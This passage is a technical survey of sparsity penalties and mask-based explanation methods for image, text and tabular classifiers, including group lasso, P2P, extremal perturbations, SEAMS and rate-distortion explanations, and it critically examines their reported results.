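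This rule favours large groups. A group of 100 pixels with evidence of 0.1 each has a norm of 1, more than the pair's 0.85. The usual correction is to multiply λ by the square root of the group's size, so that the threshold applies to the typical evidence per feature.

The sparse group lasso adds an ℓ1 term:

λ₁ Σⱼ |mⱼ| + λ₂ Σ_g ‖m_g‖₂

The sparse group lasso favours few groups and also few features within each group. If a pair of features has evidence (0.9, 0.2), the group lasso with λ = 0.3 keeps both, at about (0.61, 0.13), while the sparse group lasso with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.3 gives (0.3, 0). This suits groups that contain some irrelevant features, such as a set of related medical measurements. It suits image regions less well, because it can break them up into scattered pixels again.

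The fused penalty needs no groups. It charges for differences between neighbours:

λ Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|, summed over neighbouring features i and j

For images, this penalty is called total variation. It is lower for solid areas with short outlines. A 4 by 4 block of selected pixels has a penalty of 16, the length of its outline, while 16 isolated pixels have a total penalty of 64. The fused lasso combines this penalty with an ℓ1 penalty, because a mask that keeps everything has no differences between neighbours and would otherwise have a penalty of zero.

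The table compares the penalties on four features in a row, with groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} and every λ set to 1.

| Mask | ℓ1 | Group | Sparse group | Neighbour differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.41 | 0 |

The group penalty is the same for the second and third masks because it doesn't depend on which features are adjacent. The last row shows that dimming can be a problem, since none of these penalties is higher for the dimmed mask than for the best binary mask. Many image methods avoid this problem by giving each region a single mask entry that must be 0 or 1. Each region is then one large feature, so an ordinary count or budget works.

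### One group per column

In a table, each column can supply a group. A neural additive model gives every column its own small network and adds up the outputs:

β + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

An ℓ1 penalty on individual weights could set some weights to zero in each of these subnetworks without removing any subnetwork entirely. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) instead treats all the weights of one subnetwork as a group and applies the group lasso. When all the weights in a group reach zero, the subnetwork outputs zero for every input, so the model no longer uses that feature. If each subnetwork has a single weight, the method reduces to the ordinary lasso.

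The paper proves that this can recover exactly the relevant columns in a simplified model whose hidden layers keep their random starting weights. The proof also assumes that the relevant columns do not predict the irrelevant ones too well, and that λ is large enough to remove the irrelevant columns but small enough to keep the relevant ones. In an experiment on synthetic data with all the weights trained, the method found the 4 relevant columns out of 24.

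On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the method kept 5 of 13 columns and reached 75.6% accuracy, against 75.3% for the model with all 13. One of the selected features was whether the defendant was African American, which an auditor would want to know. The method did worse on California house prices, where it dropped only one of eight columns but the squared error rose from 0.451 to 0.567. Some of that rise may come from the group lasso shrinking the weights it keeps, as the ℓ1 penalty also does.

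Researchers have also begun to use group penalties on a network's internal features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few learned features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. When the network handles both images and text, many of these features respond to only one of the two. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, pair a feature's activation z for an image with its activation w for the matching text, and penalise √(z² + w²), which is smaller when the image and text share a feature than when they use separate ones. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, group the patches of an image into regions and add an exclusive penalty, the square of a feature's total activity across regions. One feature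 with activity 1 in each of two regions adds 4 to the penalty, while two features with activity 1 in one region each add 2 in total, so features tend to be active in fewer regions. The exclusive penalty alone raised the overlap between features and regions from 0.524 to 0.568, but it made patches in the same region share fewer features (0.080, down from 0.199). Adding the group penalty gave 0.555 for overlap and 0.153 for sharing. Part of the gain in overlap comes from the choice of measure, because Liao and colleagues scored it against the same kind of regions that they used in training.

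### Features that matter only together

An additive model cannot represent evidence that depends on two features jointly, and neither can an explanation that adds up a separate score for each feature.

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, made an early attempt to deal with this. Their "group-feature" is any set of up to k features, and its importance is the largest increase in the loss that a limited change to those features can cause. The groups are not fixed in advance, and no group lasso is involved. To make the search feasible, they replaced the limit of k with an ℓ1 penalty and approximated the loss, which leaves a change Δ that maximises

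gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖₂²

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that records how the effect of changing one feature depends on the others.

Their simpler version leaves out H. Each feature then has a separate solution, a soft-thresholded gradient, so the features in a group do not interact. Including H allows interactions, but Singla and colleagues also proved that, without the ℓ1 term, H hardly changes the result when the classifier is confident and there are many classes. They reported less noisy explanations on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. For confident predictions, that improvement probably comes more from the thresholding than from any interaction between pixels.

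You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, showed more exactly where single-feature scores fail. They attribute the failure to "correlated" features, but in their theorem this means features that the function multiplies together. The smallest example of the theorem's function is

f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃

with all three features equal to 1 and removed features set to 0. For any set of features, the scores should add up to the output when only that set is present. Each feature alone gives an output of 0, so every score should be 0. However, features 1 and 2 together give 1, features 2 and 3 together also give 1, and all three give 2. The best compromise assigns a score of 1 to feature 2 and 0 to the others. It is off by 1 for feature 2 alone and by 1 for the full set, and no other choice brings the total error over the eight possible sets below 2.

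Scoring groups of features solves this problem. If {1, 2} and {2, 3} each get a score of 1, and a group counts only when all its features are present, the error is zero for every set. You et al. proved that m group scores are enough for any polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features.

Their conclusion that single-feature models are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data goes too far. It rests on the total error, which seems to grow exponentially with the number of features. But the exponential growth is a curve fitted to calculations for 2 to 20 features, and the total runs over all subsets, whose number doubles with every added feature. The fitted total grows by about 22% per feature in the insertion test and by 94% in a similar deletion test, so the average error per subset falls. This average can still hide large errors on individual subsets. For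 a product of 20 features, the best scores in the deletion test are about 0.1 each, yet deleting any one feature reduces the output from 1 to 0.

The theorem also doesn't help find the groups, and a real network might need a great many. You et al. therefore built a system that learns them. For each image, an attention module proposes up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image's patches. A frozen, pretrained classifier makes a prediction from each group alone. The system then adds these predictions together using weights chosen by a second module, and many of the weights can be zero. Training uses only class labels.

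On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the system had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 30.6% for the best alternative and 53.7% for FRESH, which bases its prediction on a single group. Performance levelled off at five groups, and using only two raised the error by 6 percentage points. This fits the theory, but the original classifier's error was 9.7%, so forcing a prediction into a sum of parts still raises the error substantially, even when the parts are learned.

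### Regions, phrases and learned widths

For photographs, the most common groups are superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The SLIC algorithm finds them by clustering pixels by colour and position. The method in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for subset-minimal sets of SLIC superpixels that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original score when the rest of the image is blurred. One image often has several such sets.

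Groups can also be applied after a method has scored individual pixels. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that keeping the highest-scoring pixels may produce highly fragmented explanations. Its alternative keeps a superpixel if a large enough share of its pixels score above a threshold. The threshold is the highest one at which the classifier still predicts the original class.

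*Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) learns groups from unlabelled data. On images of the digits 3 and 8, it found seven groups of pixels, and the top-ranked group covered places where the digits differ, such as the upper-left loop of the 8. It uses the same groups for every image, which makes sense for digits that always sit in the same place but would be hard to apply to photographs, where the object can be anywhere.

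In text, the obvious group is a phrase. "Good" is a misleading explanation if the review said "not good", and Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, point out that readers need the surrounding words even to confirm that there is no "not". Their method, MaRC, explains a finished classifier without dividing the text into phrases beforehand. It learns how far the influence of each word should spread. The mask value for word j is

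mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−d(i, j)²/σᵢ))

where d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j, wᵢ raises or lowers the mask around word i, and σᵢ controls the width of the effect. With σᵢ = 1, the next word receives 37% of wᵢ and the one after it 2%. With σᵢ = 9, they receive 89% and 64%.

MaRC adjusts w and σ by gradient descent. Its objective rewards a high class score for the kept words and a low one for the removed words. It also penalises the average size of the mask and rewards large widths, using a logarithm so that each further increase in width adds less to the reward. Because the objective encourages wide spans but does not require them, the mask can still have a sharp edge where the classifier's output favours one.

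For images, MaRC also penalises the squared difference between neighbouring mask values. This resembles total variation, but squaring favours gradual edges. The penalty for a rise from 0 to 1 is 1 in a single step but 0.2 over five equal steps, whereas total variation is 1 in both cases.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the label. They counted a passage as found if its overlap with a predicted span was more than half of the text the two covered together. MaRC's F1 score was 0.163, compared with 0.125 for the next best method, and it fell to 0.091 without the reward for width. The learned widths help, but a score of 0.163 means that most spans still did not match. The method is also slow, taking two to three minutes for a long text.

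### Building regions into the classifier

Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method is called P2P, short for "From Pixels to Perception". It trains a classifier to make its predictions from a few regions. SLIC first divides each image into about 100 regions R₁, …, R_D, and the mask has one binary entry for each. The objective is to

maximise p(y | x_m) subject to (1/HW) Σⱼ mⱼ|Rⱼ| ≤ τ

where y is the true label, x_m is the image with the removed regions set to black, |Rⱼ| is the number of pixels in region j, HW is the number of pixels in the image, and τ is the budget. The budget counts pixels because a limit on the number of regions would favour large ones. The target is the true label, not the output of an existing network, so the masks explain only P2P's own predictions.

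A selector network produces values for every pixel, and P2P averages them within each region to get the probability of keeping that region. P2P also learns a short vector for each region so that it can represent which regions tend to be selected together. Concrete sampling turns the probabilities into a binary mask, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the masked image. The sparsity penalty is −log(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the expected share of pixels kept. It applies only while p̄ is above τ.

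The budget τ differs between images. During training, P2P draws it at random between 0.05 and 1 for each image and passes it to the selector. On a new image, P2P starts with a small budget and raises it until the predictor's highest class probability reaches a certainty threshold δ, which is 0.8 for ImageNet and 0.99 for the other datasets. P2P checks how certain the predictor is but not which class it favours. If it waited for a particular class to become likely, the choice of that class would have come from outside the selected regions.

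This makes explanations longer for difficult images, which is reasonable, but their length also depends heavily on δ. On COCO-10, a ten-class dataset that Vandenhirtz and Vogt built from photographs with outlined objects, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.8 cut the share of pixels kept from 41.7% to 21.4% and reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 82.9%.

They compared P2P with several other methods that learn which pixels to keep, including DiET, RB-AEM and REAL-X. They also compared it with B-cos networks, which align their weights with relevant structures in the input. The most interesting comparison is with COMET, which learns a soft mask that dims pixels instead of removing them. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, and its column headings show the approximate share of pixels kept. It omits DiET and RB-AEM, which were far less accurate than P2P on every dataset.

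| Method | CIFAR-10 (20%) | COCO-10 (40%) | ImageNet-9 (30%) | ImageNet (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.79 | 89.36 | 94.45 | 71.22 |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 94.56 | 86.79 | 93.89 | 70.66 |
| REAL-X | 90.44 | 83.98 | 89.31 | 69.08 |
| B-cos | 93.80 | 84.54 | 92.18 | 58.34 |
| COMET | 94.35 | 88.43 | 94.12 | 70.90 |
| COMET with inverted mask | 95.07 | 87.98 | 94.27 | 69.70 |
| P2P | 94.45 | 89.53 | 94.42 | 68.70 |

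P2P nearly matches the accuracy of the whole image on three of the four datasets, but evenly spaced pixels also do so on two of those three. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a mask has found anything important. The inverted version of COMET shows this more clearly. It brightens the pixels that COMET ranks as least important and dims the rest, yet its accuracy stays within about a point of the original and is slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-9. COMET's predictions apparently depend little on what the mask highlights, because a dimmed pixel still carries usable information. A photograph may also contain enough evidence for its class both inside and outside the selected regions. Vandenhirtz and Vogt did not report results for an inverted P2P mask, which would have been a useful comparison.

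ImageNet is the exception, where P2P's accuracy of 68.70% is lower than that of COMET, REAL-X and the evenly spaced pixels. Raising δ to 0.99 improves it to 70.23%, but the mask then keeps 73% of the image on average, which is too much for a short explanation.

The case for P2P therefore rests on two other tests. The first is localisation, the share of the selected pixels that lie on the labelled object. P2P scored 47.0% on COCO-10 and 69.3% on ImageNet-9, compared with 36.4% and 63.7% for COMET. A higher score is better only if the object is the right evidence, and backgrounds can be predictive too. Vandenhirtz and Vogt therefore also used BAM, a dataset of objects pasted into unrelated scenes. When the label was the object, P2P's advantage almost disappeared, with a score of 83.0% against COMET's 82.9%.

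The second test, insertion, starts from a black image, adds the most important pixels first, and measures how soon the method's original prediction returns. P2P recovered its predictions much faster than the other methods. On COCO-10, COMET's top 40% of pixels restored its original prediction only 60% of the time. This may be because COMET's classifier had learned from dimmed images and mostly black ones were unfamiliar to it. But Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that unfamiliar inputs should also make predictions change quickly when pixels are deleted, and COMET's predictions did not. This is good evidence that P2P relies on its selected regions more than COMET relies on its highlighted pixels.

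### Do preset groups impose human expectations?

Superpixels follow colours and edges, roughly as people do when they divide a scene into parts. A network might instead rely on a texture spread across the whole image or on a tiny mark in one corner, and an explanation made of regions could hide either. In a 224 by 224 image with 100 regions, the average region has about 500 pixels. If a classifier relied on a 20-pixel watermark, the explanation would still show the whole region, and a viewer might think the classifier had relied on the object underneath.

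This objection does not affect sufficiency, which depends on the classifier's output and not on how someone drew the regions. The groups do affect how small and precise the explanation can be. In P2P, they may also affect the model itself, because the predictor trains only on whole regions and has less opportunity to use scattered evidence.

Some evidence suggests that masks made of regions can still reveal unexpected cues. In a version of BAM where the label is the scene, 98.2% of the pixels P2P selected lay on the background, compared with 77.1% for a random mask, so the regions did not force it to choose objects. Its masks on ordinary photographs also suggested possible shortcuts, such as using pillows to recognise beds and people facing the camera to recognise fish. Vandenhirtz and Vogt offer these only as hypotheses to investigate.

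Documents are a harder test. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned pages with LIME, which switches regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Identification codes printed on the pages can give away the class, which is a known flaw in the dataset. Superpixels often obscured this shortcut, while the boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text exposed it. The text boxes also scored higher on an insertion test (0.764 against 0.374 for SLIC superpixels), and their rankings were more consistent across repeated runs.

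Part of the numerical difference may come from the number of regions. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with a background grid and refined the grid from 4 by 4 to 30 by 10, the insertion score fell from 0.522 to 0.266. An explanation becomes misleading when its group boundaries do not match the evidence the classifier uses. Human input is not itself the problem, since the groups that revealed the flaw were also preset and reflected more human knowledge about documents than superpixels do.

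Methods without preset groups also rest on assumptions, such as MaRC's assumption that evidence comes in connected areas. In a test on ResNet-101, an image classifier, removing the pixels that MaRC ranked highest lowered the class probability by 0.612 on average, compared with a drop of 0.641 for integrated gradients, which often picks out scattered pixels. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that removing key pixels in many places disrupts a classifier effectively, and that their objective discourages this.

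Explaining the same prediction with more than one kind of group is a useful check. Vandenhirtz and Vogt replaced SLIC with another superpixel algorithm, Watershed, and P2P's accuracy and localisation changed by less than two percentage points. This suggests that the choice of superpixel algorithm matters little, but both algorithms divide an image by its visible structure and could miss the same things. Using a plain grid, or text boxes where the image contains text, would be a stronger check.

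## How is a small mask found for an image classifier that is already trained?

P2P trains its classifier on masked images, which is no help with a network that is already in use. The weights of a finished network have to stay as they are, so the search adjusts only the mask, usually for one image at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, proposed the objective that many later methods adapt. They look for the mask m that maximises

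f(x_m) − λ‖m‖₁ − βS(m)

where x_m is the masked image, f is the classifier's score for the class in question, and S(m) grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. The second term favours small masks and the third favours smooth ones. (The ℓ1 norm still allows dimming, which here means a light blur over the whole image.)

Fong and Vedaldi call this the preservation game. The goal of their deletion game is instead to find the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score. If removed features are set to 0 in the toy classifier, a perfect search would return {1} in the preservation game and {1, 2} or {1, 3} in the deletion game.

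Most of their experiments used deletion and removed parts of the image by blurring them. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier, and the training photographs for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars.

### Why the first objective needs restrictions

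A mask for a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, and gradient descent can arrange them into patterns that exploit the network's quirks. Adversarial examples exploit such quirks too, with small engineered changes that make a network misclassify an image. When Fong and Vedaldi left their masks unrestricted, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, meant to delete a pole, added sharp edges to the sky and left the pole standing. Both masks lowered the class score but gave little information about what the classifier normally relies on.

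Filling removed areas with a constant colour or with noise made the problem worse, because both create sharp contrasts. Blurring creates fewer but was not enough by itself. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also shifted the image at random by up to three pixels, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position was of little use. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it eightfold, and added the smoothness penalty S(m).

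As a check, the masks for 5,000 images were simplified into plain regions and applied with three removal rules: blur, noise and a constant colour. The scores fell quickly with all three, although the search for the masks had used only blur. This is good evidence that the restricted masks marked important regions and not just patterns.

The objective also has the weakness of penalty weights described earlier, because its three terms are in different units. Suppose one mask keeps 30% of an image and gives a class probability of 0.90, while another keeps 10% and gives 0.70. If λ is 0.5 per unit of area, the totals are 0.75 and 0.65, so the larger mask scores higher. If λ is 2, the totals are 0.30 and 0.50, so the smaller mask scores higher. The smoothness weight β adds a second arbitrary choice. Fong and Vedaldi used a size penalty ten times as large for locating objects as for producing pictures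 of single explanations.

### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area. For a given area a, their method looks for the smooth mask m_a that keeps exactly that share of the image and gives the highest class score. It repeats the search for several areas and reports the smallest one that reaches a target score:

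a* = min{a : f(x masked by m_a) ≥ f₀}

If the full image scores 12 and the best masks at 5%, 10% and 20% of its area score 7, 10 and 12.5, then a target of 12 gives a* = 20%, because only the 20% mask reaches it. The user chooses how much of the score to preserve instead of how much score a pixel is worth.

Gradient descent still has to be made to respect the area. Counting the pixels close to 1 would require a further choice of how close is close enough. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect binary mask. Take the mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and a target area of one half. Sorted, it becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum of the squared differences is

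0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.22

The penalty pushes 0.9 and 0.6 towards 1 and the other two values towards 0, wherever these pixels are in the image. If raising the 0.2 strongly increases the class score, that value can overtake the 0.6, and the two swap targets. A mask with all four values at 0.5 has the right total but a penalty of 1, so the penalty also rules out dimming.

The area loss has a weight, but the weight has little influence on which mask is chosen. Fong and colleagues make it as large as they can, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the run, so that the area loss acts almost as a hard constraint.

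The method keeps the mask smooth by building it with max-convolution. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so an isolated 1 cannot stay at 1. With weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, the row (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Max-convolution instead multiplies nearby values by a kernel that peaks at 1 and takes the largest product at each position. With the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same row becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5). The edges are soft but the centre keeps its full value, so the mask can be both smooth and nearly binary. A strict maximum would pass gradients to only one value at a time, so the method uses a softened version.

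The finished mask controls the strength of a Gaussian blur. A pixel at 1 stays sharp, a pixel at 0 gets the maximum blur, and pixels in between get partial blur. In the main experiments on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, the mask areas were 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the target was the score of the full image. Each area took 1,600 steps, so a complete explanation took 9,600.

A small part of an image, such as a dog's face, was often enough to keep the prediction. In a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. This can happen when the rest of the image contains evidence against the class, like the fifth feature with weight −1 in the earlier example. Fong and Vedaldi had already seen a similar effect when blurring the back bumper of a truck raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

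Fong and colleagues also found that scores rise with area up to a* for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. If they used the same six areas, this result is less impressive than it seems, because an image whose a* is 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area and so passes automatically.

The method uses the raw score of the correct class, before the network converts scores into probabilities. A mask can restore this score to its target while pushing another class's score even higher, which changes the prediction. Anyone using the method to explain a prediction should also check the predicted class.

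### Does every smaller mask fail?

Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask is informative about a whole family of masks, because any smaller mask must fall short of the target. This would follow from the definition if the search found the best mask at every possible area, but the actual search tries only some areas and does not always find the best mask for each.

The method gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient mask. If the mask at 10% fails and the one at 20% succeeds, the method reports 20%, though 11% might have been enough. A different mask at 10% might also have succeeded, because gradient descent can stop at a mask that is better only than its close neighbours. The search covers only smooth masks, so it leaves out scattered pixels, which the previous section showed can be very informative.

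Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, give more reason to doubt that one run finds the best mask. They replace the grid of mask values with a small network, trained afresh for each image, that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and returns that pixel's mask value. One training run covers all areas from 2.5% to 20%, so the mask changes gradually as the area increases, whereas masks from separate runs of extremal perturbations can jump from one part of the image to another. But when Byra and Skibbe started the network from different random weights, it sometimes produced masks that did not overlap at all.

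They also searched for further explanations by penalising overlap with the masks already found, much as Carter and colleagues remove one sufficient set and look for the next. For one photograph of a boat, the first masks covered parts of the boat and later ones covered the water and the sky. Across the ImageNet test images, the share of the mask on the labelled object fell from 68% for the first explanation to 30% for the third. These results show how much a single extremal mask can leave out.

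More evidence comes from SEAMS, a newer method for optimising soft masks. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels with some added noise. On the image classifier ViT-B/16, the average probability of the target class was 74.2% with SEAMS and 23.7% with extremal perturbations, so far better selections of the same size evidently existed. The comparison is an imperfect test of the 2019 claim because extremal perturbations had been optimised for blur, not this kind of filling. Still, a gap of 50 percentage points makes it hard to treat one failed search as proof that no mask of that size would work.

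### What newer searches change

SEAMS returns to a size penalty but changes how pixels affect one another. It rescales the mask so that its average equals a budget α, then clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Raising one pixel therefore lowers the others, and most values end up close to 0 or 1. The search adjusts α along with the mask, with a penalty of 2α. Trędowicz and colleagues used the same factor of 2 for every network and target they tried, which is convenient, but the factor is no less arbitrary than the λ of 2017.

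SEAMS changes the removal rule more. Blur leaves colours and the rough layout visible, so SEAMS mixes the blurred image with a heavily warped, flipped and recoloured copy of the same photograph. It also crops, rotates and shifts the combined image at every step, a stronger version of the random shifts used in 2017. A region that preserves the prediction through these changes is less likely to depend on one exact pattern of pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the region is still sufficient only together with the particular filling used for the removed area.

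The values used to fill in removed pixels can affect the size of an explanation as well as its location. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) reports that, for one classifier and a threshold of 0.9, the average explanation covered 4.5% of the image when removed pixels took an average value and 13.3% when they took the minimum value. Comparing the sizes of two methods' masks therefore means little unless both methods fill in removed pixels the same way. Rate-distortion explanations, another family of methods, fill in removed features with randomly drawn values.

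SSplain combines the hard pixel limit described earlier with total variation. Total variation matters for retinal images because blood vessels are long, thin and curved. The kernel in extremal perturbations gives every selected spot a minimum width, which is probably too wide for a vessel, whereas total variation can favour a connected strip without making it thick. SSplain also restricts the mask to non-black pixels. Multiplying the image by the mask turns removed pixels black, so removing a pixel that was already black would change nothing.

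Sunger and colleagues compared SSplain with nine other explanation methods on 100 retinal images. SSplain recovered the classifier's accuracy with fewer pixels and produced longer connected stretches of vessel. Its highest-ranked pixels also matched the wide and twisted vessels that doctors use to diagnose the disease, although the objective includes neither property. Some of this advantage was built in, since most competing methods could select background pixels. SSplain also starts from a mask proportional to each pixel's brightness. Starting from a mask of all ones made the explanations less sparse and less smooth, even after 400 rounds instead of 50.

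The method is also less sparse than its pictures suggest. The mask was limited to half of the non-black pixels, but the published pictures show only the top 5% of the image's pixels. When Sunger and colleagues tightened the limit to 25% and eventually to 10%, every measure got worse. The small explanations in the pictures therefore come mostly from ranking the pixels afterwards.

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, avoid pixel masks altogether and optimise the outline of one region. The outline has a centre and a radius that varies with the angle:

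r(θ) = r₀ + a sum of K waves around the circle

Describing the region takes 2K + 3 numbers: two for each of the K waves, two for the centre and one for r₀. With K = 5 that is 13 numbers, compared with 784 for the coarse mask of 2017. The region is always in one piece and has no holes, so the search can produce few adversarial patterns.

The loss compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image before it assigns a class. The embedding should stay close to the original when only the region is kept, and move away from it when the region is removed. One penalty discourages wavy outlines and another discourages large areas. The weight of the area penalty increases as the region preserves the embedding better, so the search pushes hard to shrink the region only once it contains enough information. The weight is 1 when the cosine similarity to the original embedding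 is 0, rises to 2 at a similarity of 0.5, and is capped at 5.

On 100 COCO photographs with ResNet-50, 60.2% of the contour's weight lay on labelled objects, compared with 51.4% for extremal perturbations. On 100 ImageNet photographs, extremal perturbations had the higher share, at 80.6% compared with 77.9% for the contour. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

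Karimzadeh and colleagues also report a positive faithfulness correlation of 0.045 in their main results for DINO, a network trained without labels. But their appendix gives −0.033 for the same measurement, with a confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051, so the claim that contours are more faithful for this network is unsupported.

The method also makes a strong assumption about the region's shape. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region must stay inside it. The method also favours round shapes, so it would be a poor choice for retinal vessels. Several outlines can cover several objects, but Karimzadeh and colleagues found that elongated objects were still difficult with more than one outline. A contour is easy to read, though it may enclose many pixels that the classifier does not need.

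### One search per image or a trained generator

All these methods run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation. The table gives three comparisons with extremal perturbations, each from the paper that introduced the newer method.

| Method | Seconds per image | Extremal perturbations in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SSplain, retinal images | 29.9 | 222.4 |
| Extremal Contours | 8.6 | 6.1 |
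| SEAMS, 500 steps | 49.4 | 40.4 |
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 4.9 | 40.4 |

The time for extremal perturbations ranges from 6 to 222 seconds, so hardware and settings affect speed at least as much as the method does. Extremal Contours optimises very few numbers but isn't faster, presumably because running the classifier takes most of the time. Byra and Skibbe's small networks take about three minutes each.

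More optimisation steps do not always produce a better mask. SEAMS reached a class probability of 79.6% from a tenth of the pixels with 50 steps, but only 74.2% with 500. A longer search may fit the mask too closely to the fillings used during optimisation and so make it less reliable with a different filling.

A mask generator avoids the search by using a second network, trained on many images, that produces a mask for each new image in one pass. Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal trained one for existing classifiers in 2017, and *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains one to produce binary masks for a frozen classifier. A search that takes 40 seconds per image would take a single processor about 23 days to explain the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so a generator may be the only practical choice for large audits. Byra and Skibbe point out that a generator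 needs a lot of training data, which rules it out for many small medical datasets.

Formby and colleagues fill removed regions with noise, which would be out of distribution for a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. They avoid this problem by training their classifier alongside the generator on both masked and complete images, with a loss that keeps the embeddings of the two versions similar. On ImageNet, their classifier was 68.0% accurate on masked images and 69.8% accurate on complete ones, compared with 70.2% for a standard network of the same design. When they replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs with unrelated scenes, their classifier was 60.0% accurate with the mask, compared with 57.2% for the standard network.

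These results are encouraging, but they concern a new classifier. To explain a network already in use, one would have to freeze it and train only the generator, so the network would again receive noise it was not trained on. The masks were not especially small either, with an average value on ImageNet of about 0.5, well above the mean of the target distribution. They ranked pixels only slightly better than occlusion, a simple method that covers one patch at a time and measures the change in the output. The area under the insertion curve was 57.5% for the masks and 57.2% for occlusion.

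A generator normally returns the same mask each time it is given the same image. This doesn't make the mask unique or minimal, because a generator from another training run could return a different one. Variation between runs is easy to measure with per-image searches. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS five times with different random seeds and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between the masks, which overlapped by 52% to 62% of their combined area.

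Masks for two networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, overlapped by less than 15%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. That is plausible, but an image can contain several regions that are each sufficient for the prediction, and the search may have found a different one for each network. Giving each network the region selected for the other would test this more directly.

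For a single contested decision, such as a diagnosis, I expect most users would accept a one-minute wait. They could run several searches from different starting points to see how much the answer varies.

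## What changes when wavelet coefficients are selected instead of pixels?

Pixel masks need a smoothness rule so that their effect on the prediction doesn't come from quirks of the network. But a smooth mask cannot separate fine patterns that lie close together, so it cannot, for example, keep the strings of a harp while removing the child playing it. Selecting wavelet coefficients instead of pixels is another way to keep explanations simple. Each coefficient describes a pattern at one place and one scale. The approach developed from a method whose terms come from data compression.

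### Rate and distortion

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat an explanation as a compressed description of the input. The rate is the number of features kept. The distortion is the expected squared change in the classifier's score f when the other features take random values:

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²]

Here y agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere. The smallest rate that keeps the distortion at or below ε is R(ε).

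If f returns only 0 or 1, this restates the earlier definition of sufficiency under random replacement. In the four-feature example, keeping {2} changes the class in 2 of 8 completions, so the distortion is ½ × 2/8 = 0.125. Keeping nothing gives a distortion of ½ × 6/16 ≈ 0.19, and keeping {1} gives a distortion of 0. R(ε) is therefore 1 for tolerances below about 0.19 and 0 for tolerances above it.

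Computing R(ε) exactly is infeasible for large inputs, so Macdonald and colleagues use a soft mask s. Each feature becomes a mixture of its original value and noise, in proportions s and 1 − s, and gradient descent minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

The distortion is an average over random inputs, which would normally take many runs of the network to estimate. But it can also be written as

D(s) = ½(f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½Var[f(y)]

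so only the mean and variance of the output matter. The method calculates both by passing means and variances through the network layer by layer. A pixel with a mask value of 0.7 starts with a mean of 0.7 times its original value plus 0.3 times the noise mean, and its standard deviation is 0.3 times that of the noise. At each linear step, the means pass through the weights as usual. The variances pass through the squared weights, on the assumption that neurons in a layer are uncorrelated.

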